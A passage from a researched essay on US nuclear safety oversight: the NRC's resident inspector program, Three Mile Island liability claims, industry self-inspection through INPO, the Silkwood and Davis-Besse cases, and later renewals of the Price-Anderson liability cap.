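| The same, but around the clock at operating reactors | 1,410 | $66.9 million | 825,000 |
| Full-time inspectors plus a constant watch in control rooms | 1,784 | $80.5 million | 1,320,000 |

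Full-time inspectors would more than double the hours on site for about 30% more money. Moving from visits to full-time inspectors would have cost about $62 per additional hour, and moving from full-time inspectors to round-the-clock coverage about $26. The first figure was higher partly because it included new special inspection teams. Volgenau still recommended against round-the-clock coverage, because most maintenance and testing happened during the day. An inspector on the night shift would have had little to look at, and the NRC would have struggled to keep good people in the job.

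He had a different objection to posting inspectors permanently in control rooms. In an emergency, the reactor's operators might consult the inspector or let the inspector make the company's decisions. Permanent observation could have made it less clear who was responsible for safety.

In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter asked the NRC to station inspectors at nuclear sites, and in June the commissioners approved Volgenau's full-time arrangement. The agency obtained funding in July 1978 and planned to have 22 residents in place by the end of September. It had only eight by then because inspectors could not move that quickly. By the end of December there were 18, of whom 11 were at operating reactors and the rest at construction sites and fuel facilities.

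The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led the NRC to expand the program. Victor Stello, by then head of the inspection office, told the commissioners that his staff had less confidence in operators' safety performance than they would like. *Unit Resident Inspectors* (Stello, 1979) proposed adding an inspector for each reactor to the one already planned for each site. The commissioners approved an expansion in late July 1979, with at least two residents at most sites. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that every operating plant had resident inspectors by 1981.

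### Were residents the price of the cap?

The first permanent resident inspectors arrived twenty-one years after Congress capped operators' liability. The two may still be connected, because Carter made his request within a month of Judge McMillan's ruling against the cap, and the NRC got its funding the month after the Supreme Court restored the cap.

But the NRC justified the program on other grounds in its documents. Volgenau wanted inspectors to know more about conditions at the plants, rely less on operators' records and respond faster to incidents. He also hoped to reassure the public. The only liability he raised was that the NRC and its inspectors might have to pay if they interfered with a plant's operations. Greher and colleagues don't mention the Price-Anderson Act in their account of the program's origins. Congress also had no pressing need to offer anything in return for the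 cap, since it had already extended the scheme to 1987.

Congress was less enthusiastic than the NRC. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce approved the money but feared that inspectors would grow too close to the people they inspected. It also doubted that one person could know enough to oversee a whole plant, and told the NRC to report back by January 1980. If the committee had seen resident inspectors as a way to replace the care lost by capping liability, it would probably have been keener to have them.

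When legislators renewed the liability cap in 1975, the inspector program was a trial with two inspectors covering four sites, and the NRC had not decided to keep it. Any exchange of the cap for inspectors would have depended on that trial. The NRC's papers don't establish what legislators were thinking.

One company did connect on-site inspection with liability. In October 1979, Wisconsin Electric Power Company told the NRC that it would escort inspectors around its Point Beach plant. The NRC's *Inspector Access to Facilities* quotes the company's explanation that the NRC did not indemnify the utility or the public for damage involving an inspector's actions. Wisconsin Electric saw inspectors as a possible cause of liability, whereas the supposed bargain would have made inspection a substitute for liability.

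### The right to walk in

The company was objecting to a new rule on inspectors' access. Under an earlier draft, the plant would have been told the purpose and scope of an inspection so that it could prepare. The final version dropped this and gave residents "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to a regular employee's, once they had identified themselves and complied with the plant's security, radiation and safety measures.

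NRC lawyers explained in 1980 that an inspector who knew the site could enter without an escort, and that the operator broke the rule if it delayed an inspector longer than it would a regular employee. A plant that trained or escorted new employees until they knew their way around could do the same with a new inspector. Visiting inspectors might also need an escort in radiation areas and other sensitive parts of the plant. As for Wisconsin Electric's worry about damage, anyone harmed by an inspector's negligence could file a claim under the NRC's existing rules.

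The access rule, section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations, also requires a power reactor's operator to ensure that its employees and contractors do not tell others that an inspector has arrived (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). Otherwise, a phone call from the gate could remove much of the benefit of an unannounced inspection.

The operator must also give the residents an office. FindLaw's copy of the rule suggests 250 square feet as a guide, and the NRC supplies the furniture and communication equipment. According to the NRC's archived copy, the office must be convenient to the plant and private enough that nobody can see or overhear the inspector at work. Part of a resident's job is to receive reports of safety problems from employees, who need somewhere to talk without their managers knowing.

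### A resident's working day

Each plant now has at least two residents, and the country has about 150, including some at fuel facilities and construction sites. On a given day, they may visit the control room, read the operators' log, watch a test or repair, and ask employees whether anything worries them, according to the NRC. They also read the plant's records of its own problems to check that someone has fixed them. Some inspections take place at night or on weekends. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* explains that the residents' assessments go into public reports every quarter.

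Two people can observe only a small part of what happens at a plant, so they have to choose a sample. Stello's 1979 proposal describes how the additional inspectors would do this:

- On a rotating selection of safety systems, they would check that valves and switches were in the right positions.
- They would follow some safety tests from beginning to end. This meant checking the calibration of the instruments beforehand, working out the results independently and watching the equipment return to service.
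- Each week they would compare the plant with some of the limits in its license, until they had covered all of them.
- During maintenance, they would look for the wrong lubricant, badly tightened valves and unapproved spare parts.
- They would search electrical panels for unauthorized jumpers, which are temporary wires that can bypass part of a circuit.

Sampling is much better at revealing bad habits than isolated mistakes. Suppose a plant does a weekly test wrong every time, and an inspector watches one test in twenty at random. The inspector has a 93% chance of seeing the error within a year. If the plant makes the error only once, the chance is 5%. The 93% figure is too high if staff do the test properly when watched.

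Stello said operators tended to concentrate on whatever the NRC reviewed. This is useful if it makes them more careful, but they might neglect things inspectors never check. Rotating the items that inspectors sample reduces that risk, because operators can't safely ignore something an inspector may look at next week.

The early program fell short of this design. Residents were supposed to observe work directly, but GAO found that their assignments were mainly routine record reviews. One inspector complained of "cookbook" procedures and feared he would miss a serious problem because he had no time to investigate independently. On average, the first residents spent 53% of their working time inspecting, about twice the share for regional inspectors. They spent much of the rest writing reports, answering requests from other NRC offices and running their own offices.

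Some resident inspectors spent about 15% of their time collecting mail. The NRC would not have confidential documents delivered to the plant in case the utility tampered with them, so inspectors had to drive to a post office that might be 25 miles away. Greher and colleagues reported that the agency was hiring part-time clerical help.

### Did the inspectors know enough?

The House committee's doubts about expertise were reasonable. A resident has to deal with reactor operations, electrical equipment, radiation protection, welding and security, and nobody is expert in all of them. So the NRC made residents generalists and kept its specialists in the regional offices. Residents had to recognize possible problems but could get help resolving them. One who noticed something odd about a weld, for example, could call in a welding specialist, who would also have seen welds at other plants.

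Inspectors' training was weak at first. Those assigned to pressurized water reactors, a common American type, took a seven-day simulator course, while people seeking an operator's license normally spent two to three months on a simulator. The NRC also trained inspectors only on a Westinghouse simulator, although some were going to plants designed by other companies. GAO recommended training comparable to an operator's and found utilities willing to let inspectors attend the utilities' courses.

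After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC rushed to fill resident inspector posts. It estimated that most new inspectors needed 18 to 24 months of training before they could be the senior resident at a site, even if they had worked in the nuclear industry. It therefore drew its senior residents from the regional offices, where experienced people were already scarce. Many of the junior posts went to new recruits from utilities or the Navy, who received their NRC training after arriving at the plant. Today candidates must pass an examination by a qualification board, and qualified inspectors take refresher training on their type of reactor every three years.

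GAO also criticized where the NRC sent the first resident inspectors. The NRC had wanted experience at both well-run and badly run plants, but regional offices had quotas, and some filled them by letting inspectors volunteer for the sites they preferred. GAO thought the worst-performing reactors should have come first, and regional staff had informal data on which ones those were.

### What happens when a resident finds a problem

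Suppose a resident checking a backup cooling system finds a valve closed that should be open. The resident promptly tells the plant's operators, so they can correct it, and informs NRC managers. Under the procedure Greher and colleagues describe, the regional office handles the formal violation. The resident can then check every day whether the company is not only reopening the valve but also dealing with the cause, such as a badly written maintenance procedure. An inspector who visited twice a month might not learn for weeks whether the repair had worked.

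The NRC's response depends on how serious the problem was. Since 2000, it has rated most findings by their importance to safety, from green for the least serious through white and yellow to red. Worse ratings bring additional inspections. The agency can also fine the company or order it to shut the reactor down, but a resident inspector cannot do either alone.

The first residents had less guidance. GAO found that NRC officials disagreed about whether an inspector who noticed a developing problem should warn the plant, or wait until it became a violation and then issue a citation. A warning prevents harm sooner, but it makes the inspector an unofficial adviser to the company. An operator that relies on the resident to spot problems may do less checking itself, and the inspector may be reluctant to criticize a decision he or she helped make.

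Officials also disagreed about what a resident should do in an accident. Some thought a resident in the control room who saw a safety valve in the wrong position should only observe, while others wanted a more active role. But no one GAO interviewed thought a resident should ever take control of a plant, because the company's employees were far better trained to run it. Residents also do not approve each action before operators take it. Volgenau insisted that the company would remain responsible for safety and that inspectors would stay out of its internal control systems.

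Many reports from resident inspectors do not lead to penalties. In one early case, a reactor shut down late at night and an operator called the resident at home. The resident returned to the plant and told headquarters that there was no serious problem and that the company had acted properly. The NRC passed this on to the press. Another resident investigated a spill from a truck that people suspected of carrying radioactive material, and assured local authorities there was no contamination. In both cases, someone who did not work for the company could quickly confirm that nothing was seriously wrong.

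### Did residents make operators more careful?

Most of the NRC staff interviewed for the 1980 report thought that residents made operators more careful. Plant employees seemed to agree, and some said it was "human nature" to take more care when someone was watching. The companies were divided over whether this made the plants safer. They liked having a resident mainly because they could settle questions about the rules in person and thought the public might find nuclear power more acceptable. These were opinions about a program less than two years old, and the report was written by the NRC, which ran the program, and its contractor.

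GAO could not tell what a high or low count of violations meant, because the NRC had never defined what it expected the program to achieve. One resident inspector reported 14 violations in a year and another reported two. The plant with two might have been safer, or its inspector might have been less observant or more lenient. Some NRC officials had expected residents to report more violations overall. One speculated that residents were losing their objectivity, and another that they were passing violations to the regional inspectors.

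### Keeping inspectors independent

Volgenau had warned that full-time residents were more likely to lose their objectivity than inspectors under any other arrangement he considered. Residents see the same people every day and may begin to think of the plant's reputation as their own. Regional supervisors, who spoke with inspectors by phone almost daily, listened for any who said "my licensee."

Some of the NRC's precautions concern money and careers. Residents are federal employees, and operators pay inspection fees to the government instead of to the inspector. Under the original program, the NRC would not send inspectors to a plant run by a recent employer. Volgenau also wanted the job to be satisfying and well paid, so that inspectors would have less reason to seek favors from the plant.

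The social rules were strict and affected inspectors' families too. Residents could not join the company's social events, share rides with its employees or use the plant bus. According to GAO, they even had to be careful about which clubs their wives joined and who their children's best friends were. In a small town, the plant's employees might be the only people with similar backgrounds and interests. GAO considered a strict code necessary, but expected the isolation to make it harder to maintain objectivity and keep good inspectors. Many of the early residents also lost money when they moved, $5,000 on average. The NRC says the current rules discourage social activities involving plant employees and require residents to disclose existing relationships with them.

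Other federal agencies with resident inspectors consistently recommended giving each inspector a colleague. A second resident can question the first one's judgment and provide companionship that does not depend on the plant. In 1980 this was only a partial solution, because the second inspector was usually a junior recruit unlikely to challenge the senior one.

The NRC also planned to have special teams from outside the plant check the residents' work. These teams, which reported to headquarters, were to inspect plants across the country and assess both the operators and the NRC's own inspectors. GAO found that after about two years the teams had evaluated the management of only five sites, none of which had a resident. Staff shortages and the response to Three Mile Island had slowed their work, and by the time of the NRC's 1980 report they had not directly tested any inspector's objectivity.

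Visiting regional inspectors provide another check, since they see several plants and can notice when a resident has come to accept poor practice as normal. This check may now be shrinking. Ella Nilsen of CNN reported in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (2026) that NRC officials had proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40%. The officials said residents would not be affected, which implies the cuts would fall on visiting inspectors.

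Finally, residents have to move on. In 1980 the NRC planned postings of three to five years, and the limit is now seven. Rotation reduces the risk that an inspector will grow too close to the staff, but it also removes someone who has spent years learning how the plant works. In practice, residents have often left long before the limit. A staff study by the NRC (1997) found that the average resident had been at their current site for 1.36 years, down from 1.79 in 1994. If postings were equally long and evenly staggered, they would have lasted about 2.7 years, and plants would have lost their residents' knowledge more than twice as often as the seven-year limit requires.

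## 1979–2002: accidents and lawsuits test the arrangement

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, led the NRC to speed up its resident inspector program and brought the liability scheme its largest number of claims. On March 28, a valve stuck open in the plant's Unit 2 reactor, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report drafted for the NRC, attributes the accident to a combination of equipment failures, design problems and workers' errors. Very little radioactivity left the site, and according to the report, there were no detectable effects on the health of workers or the public.

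### Quick payments and slow lawsuits

On March 30, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area within five miles of the plant. The insurers already had people in Harrisburg and opened a claims office the next day. They advertised in local newspapers and gave families money for food, lodging and travel. Payments began at almost $12,000 on the first day and peaked at $167,286 on April 9, according to an industry summary quoted in *Making Victims Whole* (Lerner, 2014). In total, 3,170 people received about $1.2 million for evacuation costs, or roughly $380 each, and 636 people received about $92,000 for lost wages. The adjusters asked families to return whatever they didn't spend, and families returned several thousand dollars, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

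Larger claims took longer to settle. In September 1981 the insurers settled a group of lawsuits by paying $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. *Legal History of Three Mile Island*, by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, records more than 15,000 claims on the $20 million, an average of no more than about $1,300 each. Some people who blamed the accident for injuries also settled. In February 1985 a county judge approved $3.3 million for 19 cases, including $1,095,000 for a five-year-old boy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island settlements total $3.3 million*.

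People with health claims who went to court did much worse. The NRC had decided that the accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so the 1966 waiver of the companies' defenses did not apply, and plaintiffs had to show that the operator had breached a duty. A federal appeals court made that easier in 1995 by ruling that a release of radiation above the regulatory limits would count as a breach. But plaintiffs also had to prove that the radiation had made them ill, and in 1996 Judge Sylvia Rambo ruled against about 2,000 of them because their evidence did not show high enough doses. The appeals court upheld her ruling for ten test cases, and the last of the litigation ended in 2003.

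The scheme therefore worked well for people who lived near the plant and had receipts for expenses such as hotel stays. The hard claims took up to 24 years to resolve, and the rule that Congress had written to help such victims never took effect. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers the plants, says in its company history that all the Three Mile Island claims were dismissed, but this can only refer to the claims that remained after the settlements.

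### The accident did not test the cap

Insurers paid a total of about $71 million. By 1997 they had paid $42 million to claimants and $28 million in expenses, so about 40% of the money went to handling and fighting claims. The plant's private insurance covered up to $140 million, and the liability cap was $560 million. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that no nuclear accident since 1957 has caused public damage exceeding the first layer of insurance. Operators have therefore never had to pay a retrospective premium, and Congress has never had to act on its promise to review an accident that exceeds the cap.

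The owner's losses were far larger. The cleanup took about twelve years and cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers paid on liability claims. The liability cap did not limit this cost, so the owner had a strong reason to prevent a meltdown regardless of what it would owe victims. After the accident, the NRC worried that an operator might be unable to pay for a cleanup and began requiring insurance for it.

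This ratio depended on the containment building keeping almost all the radioactivity inside. In a much worse accident, most of the losses would have been outside the plant. An owner who feared only a repeat of Three Mile Island would take good care of the reactor but might spend too little on containment or evacuation planning, which mainly protect other people.

### What the insurers' engineers looked for

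American Nuclear Insurers sets each plant's premium based on the reactor's type, size, use, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually matter most. To assess operating history, the insurer compares the reactor's releases, regulatory performance and abnormal events with those of all the other reactors it insures, then adds a charge or gives a credit. Operators can therefore lower their premiums by being careful, which they could not do with the government's old indemnity fee.

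The reward is small, however. Arceneaux and colleagues put the average 2019 premium for a single-reactor site at $987,000. A reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts and sells its electricity at $30 per megawatt-hour earns $720,000 a day. A year's premium is less than the revenue from a day and a half of operation, so an operator would lose more from a brief shutdown than from the worst rating an insurer would plausibly give it.

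Some of the premium also depends on other operators' behavior. The insurers put about three-quarters of it into a reserve fund and, ten years later, return whatever part the industry's claims allow. They returned 58% of the reserve money paid in 1988 but only 22% of that paid in 1989. Every operator's refund shrank by the same proportion, whether or not its own plant had caused claims.

The insurers also sent engineers to power plants. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) describes periodic inspections by the pool's Liability Engineering Department. The department wanted to protect the pool's assets, and it had come to see claims over workers' routine radiation exposure as a more realistic source of losses.

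That priority made sense for an insurer, but the public's was different. After Three Mile Island, the pool covered up to $160 million per plant. If a reactor had a one in 20,000 yearly chance of a disaster that used up the policy, the pool's expected loss from such a disaster was $8,000 a year, whether the damage was $160 million or $7 billion. An engineer whose employer pays only the first $160 million has limited reason to look for ways to make the worst accidents less severe.

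The pool's later claims support its worry about lawsuits. Its insurers spent about $371 million on expenses for 243 incidents reported between 1957 and 2018, including $291 million on ten class actions. They spent nearly two and a half times as much on expenses as on compensation, and found no relationship between the radiation dose behind a claim and the legal cost of fighting it. The pool supplied these figures and has an interest in depicting the lawsuits as groundless. But if the figures are roughly right, an insurer could save more by getting plants to keep good exposure records than by preventing a rare meltdown.

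Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power plants*, reports a statistical relationship between measures of plant safety and liability and property premiums. But insurers charge more for a bad record, so one would expect a relationship even if premiums had never changed an operator's behavior.

### Operators inspect one another

In 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required it. The operators pay for it. Its teams, which include experienced people from other plants, inspect each member's plant and report privately to the company. INPO also collects good practices and shares them across the industry.

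Chief executives are central to how INPO works. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, chairman of the company that owned the Cook nuclear station, credited INPO's success to their involvement. An executive who can dismiss a federal inspector as a bureaucrat will find it harder to dismiss the heads of other utilities, who know the business and have heard how badly the plant is doing. Confidentiality probably makes the reviews franker, but it also prevents the public from checking them.

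INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), Joseph Rees's book about the institute, describes how it dealt with Philadelphia Electric. The NRC ordered the company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had warned the company's managers, but they did not heed the warnings. As Trout summarizes the episode, INPO took the exceptional step of sharing the warnings with the company's board and the NRC, and both the chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs.

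This is the best evidence that private oversight had real power, because one can trace a change in a company's top management to something INPO did. But the NRC had already closed the plant, and every idle day was costing the company money, so the board had another reason to replace its managers. INPO's threat to tell the NRC also depended on the NRC having the power to act. Trout himself lists a constant threat of government regulation among the conditions that made the industry's self-regulation succeed, along with peer pressure and a shared dependence on public trust.

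### Why one utility cared about another's reactor

Devanney, who writes a blog hostile to the NRC, argues that operators belatedly realized after Three Mile Island that the Price-Anderson Act made them one another's insurers, so they created INPO to inspect one another. If he is right, the liability scheme led the industry to inspect itself, which would be a strong argument for copying it.

The sums involved make it doubtful that this is the full explanation. An accident at another company's plant could cost an operator at most $5 million per reactor in retrospective premiums, while a one-month shutdown would cost it more than $21 million at the electricity price used above. An accident anywhere could lead the NRC to close similar reactors or impose expensive changes on all of them, and it could turn the public against nuclear power. Marvin Fertel, president of the industry's policy organization,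 told Claims Journal that INPO's purpose was to make sure no operator did anything to hurt the whole industry. The pool of retrospective premiums also existed before the accident and had not led to anything like INPO, although operators may not have believed that a meltdown would happen.

Insurance did strengthen INPO in another way. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers damage to the plants themselves. It requires its members to belong to INPO, so a utility that INPO expelled would have trouble insuring its plant. The members also bear one another's losses. If sixty owners had shared the Three Mile Island cleanup equally, each would have paid about $16 million, more than three times the retrospective premium for one reactor.

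Shared financial exposure probably gave operators a reason to police one another, but much of that exposure came from property damage, lost output and regulation, which are unrelated to a cap on what victims can collect. The retrospective premium is part of the liability scheme, but Congress could have required it without a cap.

Many people in the industry cite reactors' reliability as proof of INPO's success. American reactors were running about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island, and by 2010 they had been running more than 90% of the time for three years. Wolak and Taylor, who studied nuclear power for lessons about regulating banks, credit INPO with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. A reactor that rarely breaks down is probably well run. But owners earn more when their reactors run, so they had a reason to pursue reliability even without INPO,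 and a company can keep a reactor running by putting off an inspection.

### Silkwood: inspection did not replace lawsuits

While the Three Mile Island claims were still in the courts, the Supreme Court had to decide whether a company under federal safety regulation could also owe punitive damages under state law. Juries award these damages to punish a defendant, in addition to compensating the victim for losses.

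Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plutonium fuel plant in Oklahoma. In November 1974, tests found plutonium on her body and in her apartment, and she died in a car crash days later. Her family sued over the contamination. Kerr-McGee suggested she had taken the plutonium from the plant herself, but in 1979 a jury awarded her estate $505,000 for injury and property damage and $10 million in punitive damages.

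A federal appeals court threw out the $10 million. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, and the court reasoned that punishing a company for running an unsafe plant is a way of regulating safety. The argument has some force, because a company that expects a jury to punish it for some practice will stop, just as if a state inspector had banned the practice.

The Supreme Court reversed this part of the ruling five to four in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* in January 1984. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, considered whether Congress had intended federal regulation to displace state damages. The Price-Anderson Act did not apply to this plant, but White inferred from its history that Congress had assumed people injured by nuclear accidents could still sue under state tort law. Federal law gave them no remedy, and he found it hard to believe that Congress would have taken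 away their only recourse without mentioning it. A company could also pay both a federal fine and state punitive damages for the same incident without breaking either law. White acknowledged a tension between exclusive federal control of safety and state punishment for unsafe conduct, but concluded that Congress had been willing to accept it.

The decision weighs against reading the nuclear regime as a trade of liability for inspection, because Kerr-McGee would have had a much better case if Congress had meant federal oversight to replace lawsuits. The law kept both, a combination that Shavell's model supports, so a company that had satisfied its inspectors could still lose in front of a jury.

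Kerr-McGee settled with the Silkwood family in 1986 for $1.38 million, about 13% of what the jury had awarded. But American Nuclear Insurers told the NRC that personal injury lawsuits had multiplied after 1979, and named the Silkwood verdict and Three Mile Island as the causes. The insurers objected that punitive damages give a few victims a windfall at the expense of the rest, which is a fair point when everyone draws on one limited fund. They also thought such awards undercut the government's job of penalizing safety violations.

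Congress gave them part of what they wanted. The Act now forbids punitive damages when the federal government would have to pay under an indemnity agreement. The ban protects the Department of Energy's contractors but not the operators of large commercial reactors, because those reactors no longer have a federal indemnity.

### Counting violations

It is harder to find out whether the NRC's resident inspectors made plants safer. Violation counts don't settle the question, since GAO had already found in 1979 that nobody could tell what a high or low count meant. Inspectors would report violations in 10% of their inspections at a plant that breaks the rules 10% of the time if they caught every violation, but also at a plant that breaks them 40% of the time if they caught only a quarter.

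The economist Jonathan Feinstein addressed this problem in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989). He used the NRC's inspection records to jointly estimate the chance that a plant was violating the rules and the chance that an inspector would notice a violation. The general idea is that violations depend on the plant and detection depends on the inspector. If one inspector reports violations in 30% of visits to a plant and another in 10%, and the plant behaves the same way for both, the plant must be breaking the rules at least 30% of the time, and the second inspector must be missing at least two-thirds of the violations.

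The assumption that plant staff behave the same way around both inspectors is weak, because they may be more careful around the stricter one. That extra care is the benefit residents should bring. An estimate of undetected violations can show how much inspectors miss, but measuring how many violations they prevent would require a comparison with similar plants that had no resident.

The NRC had a brief chance to compare plants with and without resident inspectors in 1978, when only some had them. Even then the comparison would have been poor, because some inspectors had volunteered for the sites they preferred. Three Mile Island then changed practice at every plant, and by 1981 every operating plant had residents. The official reviews of the program, by GAO in 1979 and the NRC in 1980, came too early to measure its effect on accidents and relied heavily on interviews.

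INPO, the resident inspectors and the new rules on cleanup insurance all arrived within a few years of each other, and the liability cap applied to everyone throughout. If plants became safer after 1979, any of these could be responsible, as could better training or reactor workers' fear after Three Mile Island.

American reactors ran for roughly 2,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) between 1980 and 2002 without another meltdown. The chance of that was 90% if each reactor had a one in 20,000 risk of a meltdown per year, but it was still 37% if the risk was ten times as high.

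### A hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

The period ended with a near miss at a plant that had resident inspectors. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, found a hole about six inches deep in the steel. Boric acid, which nuclear plants add to the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked through the crack and eaten away the steel over several years. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was still holding back the pressurized water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown.

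The residents could not have seen the hole on their daily rounds, because insulation covered the lid and people could examine it only during refueling shutdowns, about every two years. But there were symptoms elsewhere. Workers repeatedly had to clean or replace radiation monitor filters and air coolers fouled by rust and boric acid. The residents knew about some of these problems, but nobody connected them with the lid. Later in 2002, an NRC task force concluded that the agency had failed to put together information it already had.

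The NRC's choice of generalists as residents was a disadvantage here. A corrosion expert might have asked where all the rust was coming from, but to a generalist, a clogged filter may look like a maintenance nuisance that the company is already dealing with. INPO's evaluations and the insurers' inspections of the plant did not lead the company to find the hole in time either.

Better inspection would not have solved every problem in the NRC's oversight of Davis-Besse. In August 2001 the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to check their nozzles for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a refueling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by December 31, but the agency then agreed to let it run until February 16.

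The NRC's inspector general reported on that decision in December 2002. He found that the agency had made it largely to reduce FirstEnergy's costs. He also found that the agency appeared to want absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut down a plant, when it should have asked whether it had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, disputed these findings.

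FirstEnergy had made the decision harder. In 2006 it acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running, and agreed to pay $28 million. Even with two resident inspectors at the plant, the NRC relied on the company's account of its own earlier inspections of the lid.

Because no radiation reached the public, the liability scheme had nothing to pay for. The discovery still cost FirstEnergy about $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity during a two-year shutdown. But in late 2001 the company did not know there was a hole in the lid, and 47 more days of operation were worth about $30 million to it at $30 per megawatt-hour. Even at 2019 prices, a year of liability insurance for a plant like Davis-Besse cost about $1 million, so no discount for a good safety record could have matched that $30 million.

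## 1988–2026: the cap is renewed while the regulator weakens

The Price-Anderson Act expired on August 1, 1987, and Congress took a little over a year to renew it. Reactors already covered by the Act kept their protection, so the lapse mattered mainly to the contractors that ran laboratories and weapons plants for the Department of Energy. Several of their contracts came up for renewal that autumn.

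Companies had often told Congress that they would not do nuclear work without the Act, and now they had to decide whether to do it. The University of California signed new contracts for three laboratories, including Los Alamos, with a weaker indemnity under a different law, but General Electric turned down a project offered on the same terms. According to Brown, some congressional staff cited the university as proof that a major contractor would work without Price-Anderson. However, the university still had an indemnity, so we can't tell from its decision whether it would have worked without one.

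### Fines instead of repayment

The renewal was slow partly because Congress could not agree on who should pay if a contractor caused an accident through serious misconduct. The department's indemnity covered even reckless contractors. Starting in 1985, environmental groups and some members of Congress wanted the government to compensate victims and then recover the money from the contractor, a right called subrogation. Senator Howard Metzenbaum of Ohio proposed subrogation in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct.

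Contractors objected that courts cannot reliably distinguish degrees of negligence, so the change would produce more lawsuits. They also could not have insured against the risk, because the nuclear insurers thought a private market for such cover was very unlikely to develop. The department at first said it would not object to subrogation for the worst misconduct, but by 1987 the Secretary of Energy was warning of a presidential veto.

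In July 1987, the House rejected an amendment on repayment and fines by 226 votes to 193. After Metzenbaum threatened a filibuster in the Senate, Senator Bennett Johnston, who chaired the Energy Committee, agreed to civil and criminal penalties for contractors that broke the department's nuclear safety rules. On March 16, 1988, the Senate adopted the penalties by 94 to 0. It set subrogation aside by 53 to 41, even though an amendment had capped a contractor's repayment at the amount of its fee. Brown wrote for the contractors, but the votes support his description of the penalties as "essentially" a "compromise substitute" for subrogation.

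The same law required the department to indemnify every contractor whose work could harm the public. Previously, its regulations allowed routine indemnity only if an official found that an accident could cause at least $60 million in damage.

This is closer to an explicit trade than anything in the 1957 or 1975 laws. Contractors still paid nothing for the harm they caused, but they now faced fines of up to $100,000 a day for breaking safety rules, whether or not anyone was hurt. Such fines can restore some of the care that an indemnity removes if someone detects the violations. If the department has a 10% chance of discovering a violation that lasts 30 days, the contractor's expected fine is up to $300,000.

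The fines were small compared with the possible harm. The government later settled a lawsuit over contamination from the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado for about $325 million. At the maximum fine, a contractor would have to break one rule for almost nine years to owe that much. A contractor that broke the rules also kept its indemnity. The department also needed rules to enforce. It did not publish its procedures for imposing fines until 1993, and its radiation protection standards took effect in January 1994. Contractors therefore had compulsory indemnity for about five years before the fines became a practical threat.

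Congress also exempted seven named contractors from the civil fines for their work at nine laboratories. One was the University of California, which ran the nuclear weapons design laboratories at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Supporters of the exemption argued that nonprofit contractors earned too little to pay large fines. Congress ended the exemption in 2005, but limited a nonprofit's fines in any year to the fees it earned under the contract that year. The House had again proposed letting the government recover money from contractors, this time only for intentional misconduct, but the final law again left this out.

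### A safety board with its own residents

In September 1988, a separate defense law created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent agency that oversees safety at the department's weapons facilities, and allowed it to station staff there. According to the DNFSB's *Resident Inspectors* (2025), the residents monitor safety conditions, brief the board, and often resolve problems by informally advising people at the site.

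At least one legislator had seen independent oversight and financial liability as alternatives. In June 1987 Representative Philip Sharp, who chaired a House energy subcommittee, said he was committed to making contractors financially responsible through fines or repayment, setting up independent oversight of the department, or both. This is the reasoning behind the supposed nuclear bargain. Congress introduced both fines and a safety board the following year.

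But it did so in separate laws, and neither depended on the other. By the mid-1980s, critics were attacking the department over safety and pollution at its aging plants, which would explain both measures even if neither was traded for the other. The board was weaker than the NRC. It could make recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, but it could not fine a contractor or close a plant, so a resident inspector who found a violation depended on the department to punish it. The board oversaw only defense facilities, while the indemnity also covered the department's other nuclear contractors.

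The department's own supervision has since shrunk at Hanford, one of the largest sites. Cary (2026), in *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*, describes a GAO report on the site, a former plutonium works in Washington State where contractors do most of the cleanup. The number of federal employees overseeing the contractors fell 31% in fiscal year 2025, from 305 to 209, while the contractors' indemnity did not change. (The headline's 37% presumably has a different base.) GAO counted 29 engineers and scientists in critical jobs among those who left.

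### What an operator owes today

The 1988 law also raised the cap for commercial reactors from about $715 million per accident to about $7.3 billion. Most of the increase came from the retrospective premium, which Congress raised from $5 million to $63 million per reactor, with regular adjustments for inflation required.

The next renewal was slow as well. Congress let the protection for new reactors lapse in August 2002, restored it for most of 2003, and then let it lapse again until August 2005, when it extended the Act to the end of 2025. In 2024, nearly two years before that deadline, it used an appropriations law to extend the Act to December 31, 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts:

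| Source of money for one accident | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums: 95 reactors at up to $165.9 million each | $15.76 billion |
| Total | $16.26 billion |

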